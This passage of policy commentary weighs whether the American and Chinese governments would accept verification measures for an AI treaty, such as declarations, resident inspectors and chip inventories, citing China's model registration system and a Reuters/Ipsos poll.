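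According to the Carnegie Endowment, China built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Officials who already register models could probably administer a treaty's declarations. Letting American inspectors check those declarations would be a much bigger concession, and Xi's general support for coordination is weak evidence that he would make it.

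American public opinion is more favourable than American policy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good. A serious accident could also quickly change Trump's and Xi's minds. On present evidence, though, the American and Chinese governments are very unlikely to accept resident inspectors or a full count of chips within the next year. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled. An agreement to exchange chip inventories, or to test monitoring equipment at one data centre in each country, would be much better evidence of consent than another statement about keeping AI under human control.
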